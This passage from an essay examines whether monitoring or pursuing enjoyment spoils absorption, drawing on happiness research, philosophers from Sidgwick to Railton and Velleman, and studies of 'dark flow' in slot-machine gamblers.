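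The jam and poster studies are evidence that people who reflect can misjudge what they enjoy, but they don't show that checking one's enjoyment reduces it. The students had already tasted the jam when they explained their reactions to it. Wilson and colleagues also report that attending to a feeling without explaining it doesn't disrupt people's attitudes the way explaining it does. It can even strengthen the feeling.

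### Wanting to be happy

Some people check their happiness more than others, perhaps because they care about it more. In *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?*, Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011) proposed that caring a great deal about happiness can backfire. If a student wants top marks and gets a B, her disappointment doesn't change the mark, but if someone wants to be happy and is disappointed with how happy she is, her disappointment makes her less happy. The researchers expected this to happen mostly when things are going well, since people who feel low after bad news can blame the news rather than themselves.

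They first surveyed 59 women, asking how much they agreed with seven statements such as "Feeling happy is extremely important to me". Among women with little stress, those who agreed more were less satisfied with life and had more symptoms of depression. There was no such relationship among women under a lot of stress. But one of the seven statements was "I would like to be happier than I generally am", which unhappy people are bound to agree with.

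The second study was an experiment with 69 women. Half read a made-up newspaper article claiming that people who make themselves happier from moment to moment are more successful, healthy and popular. The others read the same article with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched a two-minute film clip, either of a figure skater winning a gold medal or of a husband coming home to an empty house after his wife's death. Women who had read about happiness felt less happy than the others after the skating clip, but not after the sad one. They were also more disappointed with their feelings (3.1 against 1.7 on a nine-point scale), and this disappointment statistically accounted for the difference in happiness.

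Mauss and colleagues also had the women rate two abstract shapes, because people in a good mood tend to like things more. After the skating, women who had read about happiness liked the shapes less. This helps with the problem that Schooler and colleagues ran into. Becoming stricter about what counts as happy would give the women no reason to rate the shapes lower, so their mood had probably changed too. However, only about 35 women watched the skating, so the result is weak evidence.

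The authors conclude that negative evaluation causes the harm, and that wanting happiness or being aware of it does none in itself. They point out that women who read about happiness tried harder to feel good during both clips but felt worse only after the happy skating clip. Attention could also explain this result. If paying attention to one's pleasure spoils it, the effect should appear mainly in that clip, because a film about a widower gives hardly any pleasure to spoil. The authors themselves suggest that self-monitoring may have affected the ratings of the shapes, which were only weakly related to disappointment.

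In *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness*, Zerwas, Ford and colleagues (2024) tried to separate wanting happiness from judging it. In five samples totaling 1,815 people, they found that the statements in Mauss's questionnaire fall into two groups. Some express an aspiration ("To have a meaningful life, I need to feel happy most of the time") and others a concern ("If I don't feel happy, maybe there is something wrong with me"). The researchers dropped the statement about wanting to be happier and wrote two new ones about concern.

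In the three samples where the researchers measured well-being, its average correlation was −0.44 with concern about happiness and −0.05 with aspiring to happiness. People who were more concerned about happiness also tended to aspire to it more, and once the researchers controlled for concern, people with higher aspirations had somewhat higher well-being.

One sample, of 159 women, also kept a diary for eight days. Each day they picked the best thing that had happened, however small, and said whether they had been disappointed with how they felt about it. Women who were more concerned about their happiness reported more disappointment, and those who reported more disappointment had lower well-being six months later. The pattern held when the researchers allowed for how much the women worried in general.

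Zerwas and colleagues say that these correlations can't show what causes what. Unhappiness could cause the concern, since a person who is often unhappy has good reason to be concerned about it. Asking again after six months doesn't help much, because well-being changes slowly and the researchers weren't predicting changes in it. The questions about concern also overlap with those about well-being. One of the new statements about concern is "I get somewhat distressed if I don't feel happy", and people who are easily distressed would score badly on most measures of well-being, whatever they thought about happiness.

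A much larger study supports the idea that valuing happiness is harmless in itself. Huang (2024), in *Does Valuing Happiness Lead to Well-Being?*, followed 8,331 Dutch adults from 2019 to 2023 and found that those who valued happiness were generally more satisfied with their lives and in better moods. When people came to value happiness more than before, their life satisfaction was no different a year later, but they reported more positive and more negative feelings. Dolan (2024), in *New psychology research untangles the links between valuing happiness and well-being*, explains that the survey asked how important happiness was "as a guiding principle". That is close to what Zerwas and colleagues call aspiring, so the two studies agree.

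Attempts to repeat Mauss's survey result have had mixed success. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness* reports that Spanish women who valued happiness more had more negative feelings, but did not differ reliably on the other two measures of well-being. *Do people who highly value happiness tend to ruminate?* summarises work by Ford and colleagues, who found that valuing happiness went with lower well-being among American students but higher well-being among students in Japan and Taiwan. Their explanation is that the East Asian students think of happiness as something they find with other people, so those who want it go and see their friends. If that is right, the harm depends on what people do about wanting to be happy, and those who seek out friends are less likely to monitor their own mood.

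### Keeping count

Tamlin Conner and Katie Reid tested whether repeated checking makes people less happy in daily life. They had people report their happiness by text message over about two weeks, some once a day and others several times. In 2012 they reported that asking more often had no overall effect on happiness, though people prone to depression responded differently. This is reassuring for people who use mood apps and for researchers who prompt people during the day. But the result is weak evidence about checking in the middle of an activity, because someone can answer six messages a day without interrupting the best hour of her evening.

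Counting what one does seems riskier than reporting how one feels. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Jordan Etkin, 2016) describes six experiments in which people did things such as colouring, walking and reading, with or without a measure of how much they had done. People who could see the count did more but enjoyed it less, and they were less inclined to carry on afterwards. Etkin suggests that the count draws attention to output and makes leisure feel like work. This resembles what happened to the nursery-school children who drew for a certificate, although nobody offered Etkin's participants a reward.

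A walker who looks at her step count is paying attention to the number and may not be thinking about her feelings at all. So measurement can reduce people's enjoyment even when they don't check whether they are enjoying themselves. Ana's practice app could spoil her evenings this way even if it included no questions about how she felt. The count also tells her after forty minutes that she has fallen short of an hour, whereas without the app she would know only that she had played for a while.

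### Savouring

People can attend to a pleasure without destroying it when they savour it. Psychologists use "savouring" to mean deliberately attending to a good experience in order to appreciate it or make it last, as when someone holds a mouthful of wine longer before swallowing. Mindfulness is more general, since it means attending to whatever one is experiencing, including pain, without judging it.

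In a 2016 study of mindful eating, Joanna Arch and her colleagues told some people to attend closely to the look, smell and taste of chocolate or raisins as they ate. These people reported enjoying the food more than people who were distracted or given no instructions. They may have felt that they ought to enjoy it because a researcher had asked them to concentrate on it. But the Stravinsky experiment is open to the same objection, because people with a slider may have felt that they ought to find some variation in their happiness.

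Findings on what Zerwas and colleagues call prioritising positivity point the same way. People who score high on it agree with statements such as "I look for and nurture my positive emotions", which sounds much like savouring. *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, a replication study, states in its full title that prioritising positivity is a good way. These people evidently pay attention to feeling good, and it doesn't seem to hurt them.

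These results suggest that evaluating an experience does more harm than paying attention to it. Arch's raisin eaters attended to their experience without grading it. Mauss's readers graded their feelings and found them disappointing, and Zerwas's diarists did the same with the best moment of their day. The people with sliders also had to grade themselves, because choosing a point on a scale requires some idea of what the top would be like. On this view, Ana could think "this is going nicely" as often as she liked, but would start to enjoy herself less if she asked whether tonight was as good as last Tuesday.

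Even evaluation may be harmless when the judgement is favourable. A walker who reaches the top of a hill and decides that the view is the best she has ever seen probably enjoys it more as a result. If so, the harm comes from unfavourable comparisons, which are likely to be quite common because people tend to compare an experience with what they had hoped for or with the best they remember. Savouring can also become evaluation. Someone who tells herself to make the most of the last evening of her holiday has set a standard that the evening may not meet.

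Researchers could test the idea properly by repeating the music experiment with four groups. One group would attend to how the music made them feel without judging those feelings, one would rate their happiness, one would rate the loudness, and one would simply listen. If evaluating their happiness is what reduces people's enjoyment, only the group rating happiness should enjoy the music less. If attention to oneself reduces it, the group attending to their feelings should also enjoy the music less. If any extra task is enough, the group rating loudness should enjoy the music no more than the group rating happiness.

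The distinction between attention and evaluation is less useful for understanding absorption. Eating a raisin or looking at a view takes so little attention that some people would otherwise be thinking about work, and savouring brings their attention back to what they are doing. Improvising already takes nearly all of Ana's attention. If she stops to appreciate how the last phrase made her feel, she has less attention for finding the next one, even if she makes no judgment. She might enjoy the evening more but be less absorbed in it, and if her friend asked only how much she had enjoyed herself, her answer would reflect the extra enjoyment but not the lost absorption.

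## Goods that are lost when people aim at them

Trying to enjoy an evening is different from checking whether one is enjoying it. Ana could check without wanting to change anything, or she could set out to have a lovely evening and then not think about it again. In practice, trying tends to lead to checking, because someone who wants a result also wants to know whether she is getting it. Trying itself may also do harm. In the Stravinsky experiment, people who tried to feel happy rated their mood lower.

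If people lose some goods by pursuing them, any standard that counts those goods as worth having might seem flawed. Philosophers have mostly discussed this worry in connection with happiness.

### Sidgwick's paradox

The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, described a "fundamental paradox of Hedonism": people who are too intent on pleasure get less of it. A hunter who keeps his mind on his own pleasure never becomes eager enough to enjoy the chase fully. A scholar needs a curiosity that takes her mind off herself. Artists get intense pleasure from their work, but only when they forget about the pleasure. Sidgwick also noticed that people who play a game for the excitement need to want to win while they play, which Nguyen calls striving play.

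Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, had offered an explanation. He thought that pleasure consists in satisfying desires for things other than pleasure. If Ana wanted only to enjoy herself and didn't care how a phrase came out, she would have nothing to be pleased about when it came out well. Sidgwick thought Butler had overstated this, since people can enjoy a smell without having wanted anything beforehand. But he agreed that a wish for pleasure isn't enough to make people exert themselves fully, and some other desire has to take over for a while.

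Sidgwick's claim is more limited than the word "paradox" suggests. He thought the effect was scarcely visible in passive pleasures of the senses, and a glutton can think constantly about the pleasures of eating without losing his appetite. That fits the experiment in which people enjoyed raisins more when they paid close attention to them. Even with active pleasures, he said only that people miss the highest degree of enjoyment while pleasure is their *main* conscious aim. Ana could think about her enjoyment now and then and still have most of it. Sidgwick relied on his own experience and observations of other people, so he couldn't say how large the loss is.

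Later in the book, Sidgwick calls the pursuit of pleasure "practically self-limiting" rather than futile, meaning that a sensible person who wants pleasure will sometimes put that aim out of sight. He sees no great difficulty in this, because the wish for pleasure can alternate with an interest in something else. People also often forget their original purposes, as when someone who wanted money for what it could buy ends up sacrificing everything else to get more of it.

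Sidgwick admitted one exception. Some people hold that love or religious devotion, at its best, includes a willingness to give up one's own happiness entirely. Someone whose supreme aim is her own happiness can't be willing to lose it, so she can't have the joy that comes with such a sacrifice. Sidgwick thought this joy too rare to count for much. Ana doesn't have to give up her happiness to enjoy the piano; she only has to stop thinking about it while she plays.

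### What people can arrange but not will

Elster (1983), in *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, made the stronger claim that some states of mind come about only as by-products of things people do for other reasons, because trying to bring them about prevents them. Spontaneity is one of his examples, since a man who says something surprising at dinner because he planned to be spontaneous hasn't been spontaneous. Wanting to be natural causes the same problem. Trying to sleep makes things worse for most insomniacs, but there the obstacle is causal, since creatures slightly different from us might fall asleep by trying.

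Elster described two mistakes that people make about such states. One is to pursue them because they are desirable, which Elster called "excess of will" in an earlier article. The other is to assume that someone in such a state got there on purpose. A friend who sees Ana absorbed in her playing might ask how she does it, then try to copy a technique that Ana doesn't have.

Suppose Ana decides on Tuesday to be absorbed in her playing by quarter past eight. She plays a few bars, wonders whether she is absorbed yet, and plays a few more. On Thursday she shuts the door, leaves her phone in the kitchen and picks a piece slightly too hard for her. By half past eight she is so busy with the left-hand part that she has forgotten why she chose the piece.

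On Thursday Ana did bring about her absorption deliberately, though not by an act of will. She shut the door in order to become absorbed, so her absorption wasn't a by-product of something she did for another reason. Elster distinguishes willing a state directly from arranging for it indirectly, and this distinction matters more for Ana than his claim that attempts are bound to fail. People can't fall asleep by deciding to, but they can go to bed, darken the room and give up coffee after lunch. They can even prepare for spontaneity by leaving Saturday empty, as long as they don't also plan what they'll do that day.

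Some arrangements work only if people forget having made them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined being fatally ill and paying a hypnotist to make him believe that he was healthy. He couldn't keep the belief if he remembered where it came from, so the hypnotist would have to remove that memory too. Ana, by contrast, can remember why she shut the door without making the piece any easier.

### A standard of what is good and a way of deciding

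Parfit called a theory indirectly self-defeating when people who try to achieve its aim achieve it less well as a result, and he asked whether such a theory fails. He began with the theory that each person's supremely rational aim is for her own life to go as well as possible.

One of his examples is Kate, a writer who wants above all for her books to be as good as possible. She also believes that what is good for her is happiness. Because she cares so much about her books, she finds her work rewarding, but she sometimes works until she collapses and is depressed for a while. Kate thinks she is making herself worse off when she works that hard, and she is right. If she cared less about her books, she would avoid the collapses, but she would also be bored by her work and less happy overall. So if happiness is the standard, she has good reason to keep a desire that sometimes makes her act against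 her happiness.

The theory serves here as a standard for comparing Kate's possible lives. In the happiest one, she thinks mostly about her books. She would need a separate argument to show that she ought to consult the theory whenever she sits down to write. Parfit compares the theory to a doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient stays and dies, that doesn't make the doctor's advice bad.

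Parfit also considered theories that he called self-effacing. If a theory is self-effacing, it implies that everyone should stop believing it, because believing it makes things worse. He argued that such a theory could still be true, because whether a claim is true and whether people benefit from believing it are different matters. (A self-effacing *aim*, such as having fun at a party, requires much less. People can go on believing that the fun is worth having while they concentrate on pulling off one another's paper bags.)

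*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* objects that Parfit only moves the problem when he has people choose dispositions instead of actions, because trying to acquire a disposition can defeat itself for the same reasons. If Ana set out to become someone who loses herself in music, she might end each evening by asking whether she was getting better at losing herself. Some people may be unable to avoid this, but it isn't inevitable, because people often come to care about an activity by working at it. Sidgwick observed that even someone who starts out indifferent to everything except his own pleasure can usually become interested in a goal by putting effort into it. And even if a particular person could never become absorbed, absorption might still be good for her.

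### Changing course without keeping watch

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, explains how someone can live by a standard while leaving it out of most of her thinking. He distinguishes subjective hedonism, the view that people should decide what to do by working out what would make them happiest, from objective hedonism, the view that they should do whatever would in fact make them happiest, however they come to do it. His "sophisticated hedonist" aims at the happiest life available to him but uses whatever ways of thinking lead there, which often don't include thinking about his happiness.

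Railton's example is a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A professional advises him to care more about the game itself. He spends a good deal of time learning to do that, and he plays better and enjoys it more. He would have given up the new approach if his game had got worse. He can still admit to himself that he wants to win, as long as he doesn't think about it during every point.

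Ana could do something similar over a few months:

1. On a train in January, she thinks about which evenings did her the most good last year, and decides to play twice a week.
2. She arranges for this by keeping Tuesdays and Thursdays free, finding difficult music and leaving her phone in another room.
3. At the piano, her reasons come from the music. She plays a chord because it leads back to the tune, not because it will improve her life.
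4. In April she notices that she has started to dread Thursdays. She wasn't looking for signs of trouble, and would have preferred not to find any.
5. Only now does she go back to the question she asked on the train. She drops Thursdays, or changes the music, or gives up the plan.

Railton describes this as a counterfactual condition. The sophisticated hedonist doesn't always act for the sake of happiness, but he wouldn't act as he does if doing so weren't compatible with leading the happiest life he could. Ana meets the same condition at half past eight on a Tuesday without thinking about it. It would change what she does only if her activity stopped being compatible with such a life.

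The arrangement works only if Ana or Kate notices a sign that something is wrong. Ana will notice dread, and Kate can hardly miss a collapse. But if the evenings slowly got duller over two years, nothing might prompt Ana to ask the question. She could deal with this by reviewing her evenings regularly, say each January, whether or not anything seems wrong. The review would take an hour, and she could do it on a train so that it doesn't take time from the piano.

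### Whether an absorbed person is a wanton

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other creatures in caring about which of their desires they act on. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to resist the craving. Frankfurt called someone who lacks this second kind of desire a wanton. A wanton may be clever about getting what he wants, but he never assesses his desires.

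For most of her evening, Ana wasn't assessing her desires. She wanted to hear a phrase again, so she played it again. If Frankfurt was right that the ability to assess her own desires makes her a person, she spent two of her best hours without using that ability.

David Velleman takes up this puzzle in "The Way of the Wanton", where he argues that thinking about a desire distances a person from it. In his example, a thirsty woman may gaze at a jug of water on a waiter's tray before she realises that she is thirsty. Once she does, she may go on looking for a drink with the thought at the back of her mind. But she may also become so preoccupied with her dry throat that she has to tell herself to stop thinking about it and get a drink. As her attention moves to the thirst itself, she becomes less engrossed in doing anything about it. Velleman explains this partly by arguing that reflecting is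 a separate activity, which thirst doesn't motivate.

On Velleman's reading, a person who endorses one of her desires, as Frankfurt thought people should, reconnects with something that reflection had separated her from. Someone engrossed in what she is doing has no such separation to overcome. Velleman finds this ideal of absorption in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist book in which Woodworker Qing prepares to carve by forgetting rewards, then praise and blame, and finally his own body. Some readers object that several of the book's admired characters have no skill at anything. This is a problem for Velleman's interpretation of the book, but not for his claims about skilled people.

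Velleman doesn't think the skilled person is a wanton in Frankfurt's sense. A wanton never assesses his desires, whereas the skilled person has learned to regulate herself and can stop doing so without losing the ability. Ana spent years correcting her hands and making herself practise when she would have preferred to stop. She isn't doing either at nine o'clock, but she could.

One objection to this is that if Ana can step in when something goes wrong, some part of her must be looking out for it, so she never stopped monitoring herself. If no part of her is looking out, her ability to step in is useless, and for two hours she really is a wanton.

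The objection treats having an ability as a way of using it. Someone who speaks French doesn't speak it all day, and no part of her has to keep listening for French speakers. Something does have to prompt Ana to use her ability, but it could be a smell of burning, a sticking key or a neighbour banging on the wall. These can catch her attention even when she isn't attending to herself or watching for them. She will also hear if the music starts to go badly, since people in flow seem to keep track of how the activity is going.

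Some of the control may not be conscious. *Control, Self, and Consciousness* quotes the psychologist Bernhard Hommel's complaint that authors write about "conscious control" as if there were no other kind. If people can regulate what they do without being aware of it, Ana could monitor herself without taking attention away from the music.

These replies don't cover trouble that comes without warning. If Ana has to collect her daughter at half past nine, nothing in the music will remind her. She can watch the clock, which will probably make her less absorbed, or set an alarm. Researchers could measure how much watching a clock reduces absorption by giving some pianists an alarm and asking others to stop by themselves at a set time. Watching oneself might reduce absorption more.

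### Whether conditional devotion is real devotion

Railton's critics worry more about devotion than about attention. *Morality and Alienation*, Hojjat's criticism of Railton, describes the charge that adopting a moral theory may alienate a person from whatever makes her life worthwhile. A sophisticated hedonist loves his friends only if loving them is part of a happy life, and this can look like something less than love.

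Railton himself gives a good example of what the critics fear. John takes wonderful care of his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, he explains that people should help each other when they are in an especially good position to do so, and that he knows better than anyone what Anne needs. Anne might well be hurt to hear this, because John seems to see even his own affection from the outside. The complaint, as *The Alienation Objection* puts it in a well-known phrase, is that such a person has had "one thought too many".

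Railton contrasts John with Juan, who says that he does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. Juan doesn't justify this further until his friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping. He then says that the world is better when people can have marriages like his. He would try to live differently if he stopped thinking that his life was morally defensible. So his devotion is conditional, but Linda would have little reason to be sad if she overheard him.

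Railton thinks critics confuse being committed to something for its own sake with being committed to it whatever happens. A man can't put both his wife and his child first in every conflict, yet he can love each of them for their own sake. Railton sums this up as "Contingency is not expendability". He adds that critics have to show that a particular condition would damage the relationship.

He concedes, though, that it may matter what the condition is, and he leaves open whether commitments that depend on one's own happiness belong in the happiest lives. He also thinks it possible that the happiest people are those who would knowingly give up some happiness for other things. A sophisticated hedonist who learned this would have reason to stop being a hedonist. Hedonism might still be the correct standard, since he would have given it up to be happier, but he could no longer use it to notice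 when his life was going wrong. In this case, Parfit's self-effacing theories do have a practical disadvantage.

Ana's case is easier, because her reasons for playing can't hurt a piano. She might still hold back from the music if she valued it only as a means to a good life, but she doesn't have to value it that way. *The Alienation Objection* describes a reply called subsumption, on which caring about particular things is part of caring about what is good overall. Railton says something similar in a footnote. Nobody values a happy afternoon as a means to happiness, because the afternoon is itself a piece of happiness. If Ana believes that hours of absorption are good, she can value this hour at the piano for itself.

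### Whether people undervalue what they can't get by trying

An insomniac who lies awake trying to sleep may think that nothing is better than sleep. People usually try too hard to reach a state because they prize it, so their failure is no evidence that they rank it too low. The same is true of absorption. Ana can decide on the train that her evenings at the piano matter more than her promotion, and she can be right even if thinking about this while she plays would spoil those evenings.

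Failed attempts could still mislead people about what a good is worth. Suppose Ana's friend buys a keyboard and sits down every night determined to lose herself as Ana does. She never manages it, and after a month she says that playing the piano is overrated. She is probably right about her own evenings, but she spent them straining to be absorbed. If many people knew absorption only from attempts like these, they would tend to undervalue it, which is the kind of error the argument about Ana depends on. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is. It wouldn't explain Ana's own seven, because she wasn't trying to be absorbed that night.

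The people who apply a standard also don't have to be the people whose lives it measures. A town council that thought absorption was good for people could keep its practice rooms open until eleven, and the pianists who used them wouldn't need to know why. Another council with the same view might give each pianist a weekly target for hours of absorption and a form to record them on. Its pianists would probably be absorbed less than the first council's, but the council wouldn't be wrong about the value of absorption.

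## Absorption that people later reject

If hours of absorption were all that mattered, a council might do better to install slot machines than to keep practice rooms open. Some people play the machines for fifteen hours at a stretch and resent being interrupted, and many of them later think the machines have taken over their lives. People who step back to judge their absorbed hours can evidently notice something they missed at the time. Anyone who dismisses such judgments to protect Ana's evenings at the piano would also have to defend the hours people spend on slot machines.

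### The machine zone

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll did fieldwork in Las Vegas on and off between 1992 and 2007. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), she describes Mollie, who took hotel reservations for a living and played video poker for days at a time. Mollie spent whole paychecks this way and cashed in her life insurance. She played "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters", not in the hope of getting rich, and when she won she put the money back into the machine.

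Other players described the zone in similar terms. In an earlier article, *Digital Gambling* (2005), Schüll quotes Shelly, who sat down at about eight in the evening, meaning to leave around midnight, and lost track of time until the sun was coming up. Randall could no longer feel his hand on the machine. Archie put coin cups upside down on the machines beside his so that nobody would sit there. Sharon would rather spend two hours losing a jackpot than cash it out, because she would have to stop playing while she waited for the money.

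Manufacturers try to produce long sessions like these, which they call "time on device", because longer play brings in more money, which isn't true when Ana plays until midnight. One firm shaped its seats so that players' legs wouldn't go numb, and another programmed its video poker to deal faster when the player sped up.

Most of the gamblers Schüll interviewed called themselves addicts or problem gamblers, and she met the majority through Gamblers Anonymous and a clinic. Their accounts describe what the zone is like for people who have come to harm, but can't establish how often it harms people. About 1 to 2% of the general population meet the criteria for pathological gambling at any given time. By some estimates, 20% of regular gamblers have some kind of gambling problem.

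### Dark flow

Mike Dixon and his colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada call the zone "dark flow" and measure it by questionnaire. For *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (2017), Dixon, Stange and colleagues recruited 153 regular players in the lobby of an Ontario casino and analysed the results of 136. Most of the 17 they excluded had repeatedly pressed the button without looking at the screen.

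Each player made 250 spins on each of two games, using a simulator inside a real slot-machine cabinet. Every spin cost 20 cents, and both games paid back 92.4% of the money bet. Players bet all 20 cents on a single line of symbols in one game and one cent on each of 20 lines in the other. With 20 lines, they often won on a line or two while losing on the rest, so a spin might return 15 of the 20 cents, with the sounds and animations of a win. Players had 49 of these "losses disguised as wins", and afterwards they pressed the button about as hard as they did after small real wins.

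After each game, players rated how much they had concentrated on it, been occupied by it, forgotten everything around them, lost track of time and lost touch with the outside world. The average of these five ratings was their dark flow score. The players had also filled in standard questionnaires about gambling problems and symptoms of depression.

The team later ran two more studies with similar measures. Dixon, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Reward reactivity and dark flow in slot-machine gambling*, tested 129 frequent players, and Kruger, Dixon and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect*, tested 110. In both studies, the researchers stopped the game every 50 spins to ask players what they were thinking about. The table gives the correlations with dark flow in the 20-line game.

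| Study | Players | Gambling problems | Depression | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, 2017 | 136 | 0.57 | 0.51 | not reported |
| Dixon and colleagues, 2019 | 129 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Kruger and colleagues, 2021 | 110 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.62 |

Kruger and colleagues suspect that their questions broke the players' flow and hid the link with depression. That may be part of the explanation, but the 2019 study interrupted players just as often and still found a link. The samples also differed. Towards the end of the 2017 study, the researchers turned away people without gambling problems so that they could test enough problem gamblers, and a sample with many extreme cases tends to produce higher correlations. Problem gamblers made up 29% of the players in 2017, 20% in 2019 and 12% in 2021, and the correlations fell as their share did. A different laboratory, at the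 University of British Columbia, also found that players who feel they enter a trance are more likely to have gambling problems. The link is probably real but weaker than the first study suggests.

None of this shows that dark flow causes gambling problems. Dixon and colleagues think that some depressed people play because the machine keeps their minds off their troubles, and some gamblers have told them that they only stop thinking about their sadness while playing. If that is right, the zone gives them real relief, even if playing harms them later.

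The enjoyment results are the most awkward for anyone who distrusts reflection. In the 2019 study, how hard players pressed the button after bigger wins explained 6% of the variation in how much they enjoyed the session, and dark flow explained another 37.5%. If we judged slot machines only by how people say they felt while playing, the sessions most like Mollie's would rank among the best.

### Whether this is flow

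In flow, a person's skill matches the difficulty of what she is doing. On an ordinary slot machine, a random number generator decides the result, so skill makes no difference. The five dark flow ratings measure absorption, not skill, control or whether the activity was rewarding in itself. Someone watching a gripping film could score highly on all five.

Video poker is a harder case, because the player chooses which cards to keep. According to Schüll, someone who plays perfectly can get back 96% of her money or more, compared with 34% for someone who doesn't know the rules. Several players told Schüll they liked having decisions to make. But Sharon eventually stopped looking at her cards. She pressed the same buttons in the same order and watched her credits go up and down, still absorbed but no longer using any skill. A game designer told Schüll about players in South Carolina who also played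 without skill, by jamming the play button down with a toothpick.

Like people in flow, machine gamblers get immediate feedback, lose track of time and forget themselves. Some feel that they decide where the symbols stop. It is less clear that they play for the sake of playing. Mollie didn't play for money, but on Reimer's account, someone who does a thing for its own sake would still do it if she could have the feeling without it. Mollie wanted the zone, and might happily have skipped the poker if she could have reached it another way. Lavoie and Main (2022) distinguish flow from dissociation, in which people feel cut off from themselves or their surroundings, but report that gamblers may be drawn to both as an escape.

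Csikszentmihalyi's book *Flow* lists games of chance, from dice to bingo, among the activities that produce flow, so he couldn't easily exclude gambling. "Absorption" is still the safer word for what happens at a slot machine, but using it doesn't remove the problem, because absorption was one of the goods Ana was supposed to be undervaluing.

The account of Katrina, one of Schüll's gamblers, also suggests that self-monitoring does not always end absorption. She wrote that while part of her mind was lost in the game, another part stayed "sharp and aware of what is going on" but could do little to help.

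### Enjoyable, good for someone, worth doing

Csikszentmihalyi admitted that flow is not good "in an absolute sense". He reported that some veterans remember front-line combat as more exhilarating than anything in civilian life, and that burglars say nothing else is as much fun as stealing jewellery from a house without waking anyone. Robert Oppenheimer called his work on the atomic bomb a "sweet problem". Csikszentmihalyi wrote that whether a particular case of flow is good in a larger sense depends on "more inclusive social criteria".

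Whether absorption feels good, whether it is good for the person, and whether the activity is worth doing are separate questions. A burglar may greatly enjoy a night of breaking into houses and, if nobody catches him, may even be better off for it, but he still shouldn't do it. Mollie's nights were bad for her, whatever they did for anyone else. A clerk who types up hospital records is doing something worth doing, but she may gain little from being immersed in it.

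Csikszentmihalyi found that driving and ordinary work are among the most common sources of flow, but at least one philosopher has doubted that being immersed in them while the time slips by is so wonderful. The clerk may be glad that her afternoon went quickly, but mainly because the alternative was boredom. Ana, by contrast, doesn't want her evenings to be over sooner. *Analysis of Gambling in the Media Related to Screens* makes the related point that calling flow the highest level of well-being assumes the activity itself is positive.

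The argument about Ana concerns what is good for her. The burglar's case doesn't affect it, because condemning burglary doesn't involve misjudging how good it is for the burglar. Mollie's case does affect it, because she seems to be right that the zone was bad for her, and she could see this better away from the machine.

### Telling good absorption from bad

An obvious way to tell Ana's evening from Mollie's is to ask each of them about it later. One gambler told Schüll that the machine was "a vacuum cleaner that sucks the life out of me" (MIT News, *Understanding gambling addiction*). Schüll thinks most people have been in a milder version of the zone, for instance while using their phones on a train. Readers of an essay by Derek Thompson took up the phrase "zombie flow" for such absorption, including scrolling through videos. One remembered that playing Pac-Man as a child until the coins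 ran out felt afterwards like having eaten half a dozen candy bars. These comments can't show how common such regret is, or whether it makes people scroll less.

Regret is an unreliable guide because people often regret an activity's consequences rather than the activity itself. A waitress who gambled away her paychecks worried that her children would have no money for school lunches. If Ana had missed a call from a hospital while she was playing, she would regret the evening bitterly, though the music would have been just as good. Other people regret too little. Csikszentmihalyi (2004), in a later essay also called *Flow*, complained that many professionals think their work is right when outsiders see no good in it. Some people look back on a busy life and regret that they played so little.

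Csikszentmihalyi emphasized growth most, but growth does not reliably distinguish good absorption from bad. A boy learning tennis is soon bored with batting the ball over the net, so he looks for a better opponent and has to improve. Growth would separate Ana from Sharon, whose poker had shrunk to pressing buttons. But burglars also improve with practice, and Ana learned nothing worth knowing when she stumbled around a party with a paper bag on her head. Mollie said gambling had made her wiser about her chances, "but also weaker, less able to stop".

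Her last phrase suggests asking whether a person is free to stop, which depends on what they would do if given a reason. Ana didn't think about stopping for two hours either, but she would have got up if she had smelled burning. By contrast, the historian Jackson Lears describes machine gamblers who urinated into cups so they could keep playing. The *Zhuangzi*, the Daoist book with the woodworker who forgets his own body, also has a weasel that leaps about after its prey and lands in a snare.

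This is probably the most useful of these tests, because it identifies what went wrong for Mollie without condemning absorption in general. It still gives some wrong answers. A man who could put his phone down at any moment may waste every evening on it. Kate, Parfit's novelist, works until she collapses, yet she may be living the happiest life open to her. Applying the test also means deciding which reasons should have stopped a person. A fire should have stopped Ana, but an unanswered email probably shouldn't have.

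We could instead ask whether the thing people are absorbed in rewards attention, though that test fits only some of the cases. It separates a piece of music from a credit meter, but the physics of the bomb rewarded attention as much as any music, and the paper-bag game offered almost nothing to attend to. Hurka and Nguyen would disagree about how much that matters, so we would have to settle their dispute before we could use this test.

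Each of these tests requires a person to compare her absorbed hours with something outside them, such as her bank balance, her other plans or what her children need, and she mostly isn't thinking about those things while she is absorbed. Katrina made this comparison during play only with the part of her mind that the game hadn't taken up. Asking people during the activity was supposed to correct the errors of reflection, but if someone had asked Mollie at three in the morning how much she was enjoying herself, her answer would have left out most of what was wrong.

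### Guilt and respectability

Judgments made from outside can be mistaken too. Many of Schüll's gamblers had learned to talk about their play in meetings where everyone regarded it as an addiction. Mollie drew Schüll a map of her life in Las Vegas on the back of a page of her twelve-step literature. She may have been right about her gambling, but she also had a lot of practice describing it in one way.

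Reputation also affects which kinds of absorption people respect. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz saw gambling on Balinese cockfights as a drama of status and honour, but he dismissed the gambling machines at the edge of the ring as mindless and thought they could interest only women, children, the very poor and other people of low standing. Csikszentmihalyi used chess as an example of good flow, but in a 2002 article with Robert Kubey he grouped video games with television as passive and addictive. John Salisbury and Penda Tomlinson propose in *Reconciling Csikszentmihalyi’s Broader Flow Theory* that what counts as a meaningful experience of this kind depends on values people draw from their own culture.

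If Ana had spent the same two hours on a puzzle game on her phone, just as absorbed and improving just as fast, she might have told her friend that she had wasted the evening. Part of the difference would be that her friends admire the piano. Their approval may have raised her rating of seven, while guilt would lower her rating of the game. The argument about Ana depends on the errors being mostly underestimates, and this kind of bias would produce underestimates more readily for video games than for music.

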